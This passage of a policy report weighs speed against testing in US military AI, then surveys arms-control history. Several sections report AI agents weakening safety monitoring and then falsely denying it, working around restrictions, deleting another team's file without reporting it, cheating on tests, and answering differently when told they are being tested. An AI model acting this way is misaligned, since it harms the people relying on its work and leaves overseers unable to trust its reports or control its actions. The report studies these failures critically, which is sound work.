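The US Navy wants fleets of small drone boats, partly to stop a Chinese force from crossing the Taiwan Strait. During a trial off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another hit it, rode over its deck and fell back into the water. In a trial a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain fell into the sea but survived.

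Reuters attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error. The boats' own systems had trouble communicating with another supplier's software, the kind of fault that appears only when engineers put the parts together.

Trials are meant to find faults, so these accidents don't show that the Navy tested too little. Boats that stall and collide in calm Californian water would be of little use in the Taiwan Strait, and without trials the Navy might not have found these faults before it needed the boats there. But the Navy was already buying one of the designs in quantity, so it risked having to repair many boats instead of a few prototypes.

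In a 2021 Air Force experiment, a targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90 percent, Air Force Times reported. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An operator who relied on the confidence score would have accepted many false targets.

Removing barriers has not always sped up projects. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of Hegseth's projects and has not explained their status, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They support removing outdated rules but argue that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate what it buys. One missed deadline doesn't prove them right, but it suggests that safety rules were not the only thing delaying these projects.

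### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

The AI agents that misbehaved in 2026 were doing civilian work, but the Pentagon wants similar agents for battle management. OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October, according to Fortune. It later described two agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported. One of them then falsely denied it. Anthropic said in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

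The companies called most of the damage minor, but the same behaviour could be disastrous in a weapon. The imaginary drone swarm has to stay inside an area its commander chose. An agent directing the swarm might treat that boundary as another obstacle to reaching a launcher, and might give a false answer to an officer who asked what had happened.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the companies have not said how many similar tasks their agents completed correctly. The rate may be very low, but a single failure by an agent directing a hundred drones could do great harm.

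*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House responded by working with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret. Lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". Secrecy may stop attackers from learning how to evade the measures, but it also prevents allied governments and most of the officers who will use the agents from judging whether the measures work.

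### Gaps in the record

Cohen's sources said Central Command has restricted access to its inquiry into the Minab strike so tightly that only a handful of officers can read the interviews. The sources thought the interviews could have helped commanders still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon still had not published them in late October.

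The information that reaches outsiders is skewed. Ukrainian units abandon drones that don't work, so estimates of success come mainly from designs that units kept using. Reports on American systems are skewed toward failure, because investigators write about collisions and not uneventful voyages. The Defense Science Board's study of the Patriot is unusually useful because it gave the number of allied flights as well as the number of aircraft lost. For Epic Fury, there is a total of 13,000 targets but no count of mistaken ones.

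The Pentagon's other figures measure activity. Peak daily use of Maven's generative AI rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign, but a spokesperson would not give Breaking Defense specific examples of what it had produced. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, also found that the quality of the work remains unproven.

A fair test would count the mistakes among targets that staff found with Maven and among those that similar staff found without it. The closest public figures are 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather.

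Suppose Maven labels 1,000 objects in the time analysts need for 100. If analysts are 84% accurate and Maven is 60% accurate, the analysts would get 84 right and 16 wrong, while Maven would get 600 right and 400 wrong. The army with Maven would have far more real targets to attack, provided that someone catches the 400 errors first. The Pentagon has not published how many of Maven's errors its staff catch.

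## Experiments and surveys on military AI

In an experiment, unlike in a war, researchers know the right answers in advance and can change one condition at a time. The drawback is that participants know they are not at war.

### Catching a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, while algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, decided otherwise.

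Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people trust AI advice too much or too little in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most.

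In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed it and switched to a wrong answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the young civilians.

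This is encouraging for anyone who relies on people to catch a machine's errors. In the earlier example, Maven mislabelled 400 of 1,000 objects. If its users accepted wrong labels as often as the cadets did, they would miss about 33 of those errors, compared with about 73 at the civilians' rate. The true number could be much higher, because participants in the experiment had to judge for themselves before they saw the advice, whereas a Maven user starts with the machine's label.

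Algorithm aversion seemed far more common, at about 45 percent of trials in both groups, but that figure is probably too high. The researchers counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers. Their aversion counts are close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, which suggests they included people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

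The cadets were also students without combat experience, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The civilians had done the task three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets did better because of their training, but the experiment cannot prove it.

### Whether testing makes people use a system

The West Point experiment also provides some direct evidence on the norm-setting argument's claim that soldiers use tested systems more readily. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still going through it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials with the tested advisers and 4.6 percent with the others. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

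The young civilians ignored the description, although the full nine-country sample responded to it. Kahn and colleagues think cadets learn to match their trust to the evidence.

The effect among cadets is real but modest, at about four extra changes of mind per hundred trials. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description had no connection with accuracy. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a reputation for testing. Until the first serious failure, the Pentagon could get the same increase in trust by announcing poorly conducted tests.

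Good testing can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen a weapon succeed a hundred times may trust it as readily as Patriot crews did in Iraq. Putting deliberate errors into exercises could counter this, and would add some training time but need not delay the weapon.

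Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, has surveyed US military personnel with several colleagues. His work includes a 2024 study of cadets, conducted with Robert Sparrow, and a 2025 experiment on trust in AI in the "war room". According to Kahn and colleagues, these surveys show that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it. This is a reason to expect that removing oversight would make some officers less willing to use a system. But the surveys asked about hypothetical systems, and officers facing an attack may accept less oversight.

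People also use technology they do not trust. In *Exploring the Artificial Intelligence "Trust Paradox"* (2023), Kreps, George, Lushenko and Rao asked Americans about several uses of AI, including armed drones and police surveillance. Willingness to use the technology often exceeded trust in it, partly because people feared missing out or expected later versions to be better. If soldiers behave the same way, then contrary to the norm-setting argument, they will take untested weapons into battle with their faults uncorrected rather than leave them in storage.

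### Public and workforce opinion

A democracy can keep limits on weapons only while voters tolerate those limits. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz tested how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons by giving groups different information about them. Support rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, and also when the weapons would protect American troops better than the alternatives.

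This finding helps the speed argument politically, since officials who point to Chinese drone swarms can expect more public support for American ones. It doesn't show that the swarms would work. Supporters of restraint, meanwhile, may lose public support for limits just as the competition intensifies. However, the experiment is ten years old, and Americans have since seen small drones transform the war in Ukraine.

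The opinions of AI engineers affect speed more directly, because the Pentagon needs engineers to build its systems. In 2019 CSET surveyed 160 American AI professionals about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Most were positive or neutral, and respondents were more willing when a project had humanitarian uses. In a survey published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers for their views on military work done by other people. All 524 had published at leading machine-learning conferences. About 58 percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

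Most objections therefore concern particular uses, and limiting those uses could help the Pentagon recruit. The request by more than 100 Google workers for limits like Anthropic's is slight further evidence of this. But neither survey measured how many engineers turned down jobs or how long projects waited for staff, and both predate the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Language models in simulated crises

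In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, would act in a crisis. The models led imaginary countries while another model described the consequences of their decisions. All five escalated, and although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, most of the models occasionally chose a violent or nuclear attack, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 newer models.

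*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how national-security experts and language models played the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. The experts and models agreed on about half of the actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, depending on the model and whether it simulated a discussion among the players or only stated the team's decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds, so a planner could not use them to learn how a cautious Chinese general might differ from a bold one.

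In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a lie, and secretly chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the game's random "accidents" turned into all-out war.

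GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. A tester who saw only games without a time limit would have approved it as a restrained adviser. Brief testing could easily miss this fault, which matters because real crises often have deadlines.

But Payne's rules encouraged escalation. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that made concessions would have lost territory, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with confidence.

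League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result with a different game. Two models played nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they stress that they cannot tell whether the models or the game caused the escalation.

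An AI agent that plans a military campaign will always have an explicit objective, so the last version of the experiment is the closest to what the Pentagon wants from its Agent Network project. The result is therefore worrying, despite the small number of games.

### A larger test of nuclear advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a much larger study by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI, reports less alarming results. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

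In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

This seems to contradict Payne, but part of the difference comes from the number of decisions in each game. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. Small risks can add up in the same way in a system that gives advice all day. The rest of the difference presumably comes from Payne's rules, his choice of models and how each side reacted to the other.

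The answers were also unstable. When the same escalation prompt was run five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the models more inclined to choose those options. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a strike far less often when prompted in Japanese than in English.

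The models with the lowest and highest rates of nuclear threats and use, ERNIE and GLM respectively, are both Chinese. An American official therefore cannot assume that a Chinese military adviser built on a language model would be more reckless or more careful than an American one.

### Whether a game predicts conduct in war

These experiments are poor evidence of how often AI would cause a nuclear war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a leader would receive a model's choice as advice. The leader would also have other advisers and would fear for real people.

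The simulations are more useful for finding conditions under which a model's advice changes. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* for using them this way, to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. He opposes using any wargame run with language models to inform doctrine or crisis response without a safety case, meaning an argument backed by evidence that others can audit.

But a model may behave differently because it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the prompts also began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

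That one sentence cut average willingness from about 21 points to 7, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 27 to almost zero. The factor with the largest effect on the answers also changed, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence to civilian deaths in 12 of the 20 with it. This was mainly because success and public support mattered less. The weight on civilian deaths did not clearly increase across the group.

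Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. A person might also give a more peaceful answer if told that the question was a test of values. But a Pentagon tester who tells a model what a test is for could approve it for restraint that it doesn't show in ordinary use. Disguising the test as routine work would take some effort but very little extra time.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

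Most military AI will never advise on nuclear war, and a buyer may care more about whether it does routine work properly. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets credit for a task by exploiting a loophole or breaking a rule instead of doing the work. Gray Swan ran each of 20 models through 25 scenarios several times and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

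In one scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A military agent that did the same on a headquarters server could erase the only recent picture of a target.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent to 62.8 percent. The last column of the table is an added calculation of how often an agent would finish a ten-step job without cheating if its chance of cheating at each step equaled its rate in the test.

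| Model | Runs with cheating | Ten-step jobs without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 43% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | less than 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | less than 1% |

The calculation is only illustrative, since steps in a real job are not independent and many would offer no tempting shortcut. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 percent has a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between the leading models mean little. None of the published examples is military. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

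Still, the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Poor alignment is also poor performance, even for a buyer who agrees with Hegseth that slowness is a greater risk than imperfect alignment and has no interest in an AI's values. That buyer still wants the storage cleared without losing the file. If an agent cheats in half of its runs and does not admit it, staff have to check all of its work, which uses up much of the time it was meant to save.

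Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests by having another model review each agent's reasoning and actions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took forbidden shortcuts. When the institute asked the models about the shortcuts afterwards, they called them wrong less than half the time.

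Cheating also misleads buyers about what a model can do. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, studied 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheats such as looking up a published solution. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. A buyer who picked the model with the best score could end up with the one best at finding answers online, a skill that would be useless against an enemy network nobody had written about.

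In Kouremetis's study, clear prohibitions and a warning of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33 percent to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. The Pentagon therefore cannot rely on carefully worded instructions to its agents in place of testing them.

Gray Swan's results give the speed argument some support. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash may not be directly comparable. A unit that waited a year to replace its model could spend that time using an agent that cheats several times as often as the new one.

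But the buyer has to know which new model to install. Neither the company's name nor its acceptance of the Pentagon's contract terms is a good guide. Google's own models range from 8 to 63 percent, and OpenAI and xAI both accepted "any lawful use" but have models at opposite ends of the table.

Testing need not take long. At the launch, Gray Swan already had results for models released about two weeks earlier, in mid-November. A comparable military test would fit within Hegseth's 30-day deadline if the Pentagon had already written the scenarios. Writing scenarios for an agent that ranks targets would be harder, because the testers would need realistic intelligence files and would have to know which shortcuts could get someone killed.

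## Earlier weapons: when restraint served the state that proposed it

The norm-setting argument depends partly on limits changing how other states, including rivals, behave. Laboratory experiments can't test this, so the best evidence comes from attempts to limit earlier weapons.

### How a limit might pay off

A state gives up the least when it promotes a limit it already meets. The Pentagon tests and reviews autonomous weapons anyway, so it would lose nothing if the PLA did the same, and Chinese drones might then make fewer dangerous mistakes. Michael Horowitz's hope that other countries will copy the American review process is based on this idea.

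Limits may also hold an alliance together. Senator Gallego warned that American forces could lose their bases abroad because of a faulty weapon. A host country that had helped to write the test standards would have less reason to distrust the weapon. The United States has recently stayed away from some of this work. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, reported that it sent no delegation to a September meeting at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the group that met.

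Agreed rules of conduct might also prevent an accidental war. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest rules for how uncrewed warships should behave near other ships and how armed autonomous systems should signal that they are about to escalate.

They also describe how a state can protect its own weapons by helping to write a treaty's definitions. Australia wanted to join the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, but keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. It made sure the treaty's definition excluded such shells.

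Finally, a voluntary norm might prevent a stricter treaty. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came close to this position in 2021, when it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and recommended that the United States develop standards of practice with its allies.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty to ban the weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments dropped Britain's proposals for on-site inspections and a ban on research.

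At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, Soviet leaders secretly approved a huge expansion of their own programme. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight of its plants could start making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to.

The treaty included no way to verify compliance. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In October 1989 the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British officials then raised it with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year, and Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Russia's three main military laboratories were still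 closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

This case is the most damaging to the norm-setting argument, because the Soviet Union signed the limit and then violated it on a vast scale. Still, the United States lost less than it might seem. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet delivery systems could not reach any American state except Alaska. The danger was mostly to America's European allies and China.

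The United States also had a selfish reason to want biological weapons banned, since it had a nuclear arsenal and benefited if nobody had a cheap substitute for one. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale, and planners may have feared that poor countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb".

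Keeping the American programme would probably not have restrained the Soviet one. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 had a forerunner in the American work. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) adds that the Soviet programme had a domestic motive, because Soviet biology had fallen behind and its scientists "played the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country.

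The FBI and the Army also undermined the American signal by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. In a 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that such stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the stories had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The Soviet documents on that decision are still secret, so historians cannot settle the matter.

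### Blinding lasers, 1995

Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that governments declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) does not list either country among those reported to have a laser weapons programme, so they probably had little to give up. The United States had the most to lose and opposed a ban for years. By some estimates it had spent more than $400 million on such weapons, though it had not fully fielded any.

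On 31 August 1995 the Pentagon approved a contract for fifty prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them.

China was developing similar weapons. That spring the arms company Norinco had exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber", which its sales leaflet advertised as a way to injure an enemy's eyes. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which led the campaign for a ban, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the Chinese and American devices helped the campaign. Many governments had thought of blinding lasers as science fiction, and now they could see that the weapons would spread quickly.

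Members of the CCW adopted the ban on 13 October. Like Perry's statement, it uses the phrase "unenhanced vision", meaning the eyesight of someone not looking through an instrument such as a gunsight. Human Rights Watch had objected to the phrase in Perry's statement because it seemed to protect every existing American laser programme. The Army described its rifle laser as a weapon against optical equipment, but if a soldier was looking through binoculars, the lenses would concentrate the beam on his eye and blind him.

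The United States therefore got a definition it could accept, although it had opposed the ban until three weeks before the conference. Sweden had been pressing for a ban for nine years. This suggests that supporting a ban early matters less than having a vote that others need. When a forum decides by consensus, a state with an advanced programme can back a ban late and still shape the text.

China accepted the ban on blinding lasers in 1998. The treaty has no inspections, and sources disagree about whether countries have complied. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that no country had fielded blinding lasers. The Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, has reported on portable Chinese lasers that a Chinese photo report called "blinding laser weapons". It quoted a US official who worried that they broke the rules. The description also mentioned damage to night-vision equipment, which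 the treaty allows. The ban depends on what a laser's designers intended, so a photograph cannot show whether the weapon is legal.

### Landmines, 1997

The CCW's original rules on landmines, agreed in 1980, required armies to mark or record their minefields and keep them away from civilians. Many armies ignored them. Scharre and Lamberth report that by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. CCW members revised the rules in 1996 but still allowed antipersonnel mines, because any one state could block a ban.

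Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in 1997. The United States joined the final talks and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. China and Russia did not sign either.

This is evidence against the hope that weak rules can forestall strong ones. The CCW's rules did not protect civilians, and anger at that failure produced the treaty that the major powers had wanted to avoid. A voluntary norm on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if states sign it and civilians are no safer.

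By 2022 the treaty's member states had removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals. Members must report on the destruction of their stocks, but there are no routine inspections. The ban also influenced at least one country outside it, the United States, which pledged in 2014 not to use antipersonnel mines except in Korea. That pledge depended on who was president, and in 2024 the United States supplied such mines to Ukraine.

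Russia used antipersonnel mines in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans these mines. They had given up a useful defensive weapon while their most likely attacker kept it. This is one of the strongest examples for the speed argument, although it concerns a limit that Russia never accepted.

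### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often bumped or threatened each other, and aircraft flew dangerously close. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed an agreement in 1972. According to FAS, it requires ships to avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations and stay at a safe distance when watching that side's ships. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says that naval staffs negotiated it in only two nine-day sessions because they treated it as a practical matter and kept it away from politicians.

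Both sides kept all their ships and weapons and gave up only the freedom to harass each other. Each navy could see for itself when the other broke the rules, protest at once through the naval attaché, and raise the case at a yearly meeting.

*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how this worked when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the meeting was the place to complain about violations, and the American delegation went to Moscow in May as planned.

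In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said the agreement had "worked very well". He said the Soviets had stopped a pattern of harassment when the Americans raised it, and that the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

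The agreement has not ended dangerous behaviour. In 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. But the agreement is the clearest success of the four cases for the state that proposed the limit, and it also required the least.

Extending the agreement to drone boats would be fairly easy. A rule that they stay 500 metres away from crewed warships would not depend on their software, and any ship with radar could check it. Intent would be harder to judge. When a Soviet captain steered at an American destroyer, both navies knew that someone had decided to do it. If a Chinese drone boat did the same, Beijing could blame the software and might be telling the truth, since American drone boats have collided in trials. A yearly meeting would still let each side demand that the other fix its software.

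### When arms control works

Scharre and Lamberth compared attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present. They conclude that success depends partly on whether states want the limit. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which can include cruel injuries, harm to civilians or the risk of setting off a war. The limit must also be practical, which depends on four conditions:

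- The line is clear. "No gas" lasted better than rules that allowed some submarine attacks and forbade others.
- Forces can obey it in battle. Submarines were supposed to surface and warn merchant ships, but the ships could then ram or shoot them.
- Each state can see whether the others comply.
- Few states have to agree.

Researchers have found that a treaty's legal status makes almost no difference, and that in wartime fear of retaliation restrains armies more than fear of condemnation does. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that retaliation matters so much because no authority above states can force them to comply.

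AI as a whole fails most of these conditions. It is widely available, so many states would have to agree to a ban, and "no AI" is too vague a rule. Scharre and Lamberth compare giving up military AI to nineteenth-century armies promising to do without industry. They think limits on particular uses have a better chance, just as limits on particular industrial-era weapons did.

The hardest part of limiting military AI is verifying the software. If the United States and China agreed that drone swarms may attack only targets a person has picked, two drones could look identical while one obeyed the rule and the other chose its own targets. Inspectors might read the code, but after they left, the owner could load a different version onto every drone within hours. Building a banned missile takes far longer and is harder to hide. Inspectors who read the code might also learn how to defeat the swarm,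 so neither army would want to let them in.

States could get around this by limiting something visible. Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles, including those with conventional warheads, because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear weapons. States could similarly ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Such a ban would be easier to check but would take away a weapon both armies badly want.

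Another option is to limit the chips used to develop the most capable models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier ones did. It expresses "qualified optimism" about checking compliance with limits on AI that needs enormous computing power. Satellites can find the large data centers that such AI needs, but drone swarms can operate without them.

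The table applies these conditions to five possible limits on AI.

| Possible limit | Clear line? | Can a rival check it? | Military value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone boats keep a set distance from crewed ships | Yes | Yes, by radar | Little |
| People decide on any nuclear launch | Fairly | No | Little |
| Swarms attack only targets a person has picked | No, as the scattered tanks showed | No | A lot where the enemy jams radio links |
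| No small armed drones | Yes | Partly | A lot |
| A cap on computing power for training models | Yes | Partly | A lot for the leader |

The easiest limits to agree on are mostly those that would slow the armed forces least, so the speed argument gives little reason to oppose them. It is a stronger argument against the last three.

Whoever drafts such a limit also has to guess how the technology will change. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters, which the ban did not cover. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise defining a new weapon by its purpose, as the laser ban does. But a rival cannot see a weapon's purpose, so a lasting definition may be impossible to verify.

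### Does restraint last only for useless weapons?

Sceptics say states keep their promises only about weapons they do not need. Medieval popes banned the crossbow, an effective weapon, but European armies adopted it anyway. If this is a general rule, the prospects for AI arms control are poor. The newsletter essay *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control* argues that any great power will need its own cutting-edge AI, both to fight and to prosper.

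The laser ban fits the sceptics' view well. Human Rights Watch's interviews with people in the American programmes suggested that the lasers would add very little on a major battlefield. Nixon's decision fits fairly well, since he already had a nuclear deterrent, and so does the landmine treaty's trouble along the Russian border. Scharre and Lamberth themselves agree that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective.

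Some earlier agreements do not fit this pattern. Gas is useful in war, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet most states have refrained from using it. Battleships were among the most important weapons of their time, yet from 1922 the five main naval powers limited how many each could have. The ships were hard to hide, and the limits spared each government an expensive arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences in 1972 and banned a whole class of missiles in 1987, and both treaties worked for years.

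But these agreements on valuable weapons were mostly temporary. Japan let the naval limits expire after 14 years because it resented its smaller share. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 because it was worried about North Korea and Iran. The 1987 missile treaty collapsed in 2019 after Russian violations, and the United States and Russia had both complained that it did not bind China. The sceptics are therefore right that restraint on valuable weapons is fragile, but they go too far in calling it impossible. A limit on AI weapons could be worth having even if it lasted only 15 years.

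The sceptics' rule is also hard to disprove, because people tend to judge a weapon's usefulness by whether armies kept it. If a ban on autonomous swarms held for thirty years, people could take that as evidence that swarms had never been very useful.

Anyone can pick cases to suit a conclusion, so a sceptic of arms control would choose the crossbow and a campaigner would choose the blinding laser. Scharre and Lamberth reduced this problem by including many failures, but they still had to judge what counted as success, and they included partial and short-lived agreements. Even a long list of cases cannot show what states would have done without an agreement, and perhaps few armies would have bought blinding lasers anyway.

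Some apparent successes may also be undiscovered failures. During the 1970s many people thought the biological weapons treaty was working, because the Soviet programme that broke it was secret. Breaking an agreement on drone software would be easier to hide, since a state would have to conceal only a file, rather than the dozens of laboratories and factories that the Soviet Union had to conceal.

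## International norms on military AI and the positions of the United States and China

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Since 2023 governments have endorsed voluntary declarations and voted on UN resolutions. In November 2026 they agreed to draft a text on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The diplomatic record is good evidence of which wording each government accepted but weaker evidence of its conduct, because a government can endorse a limit it already meets or one that nobody can check.

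### The Political Declaration of 2023

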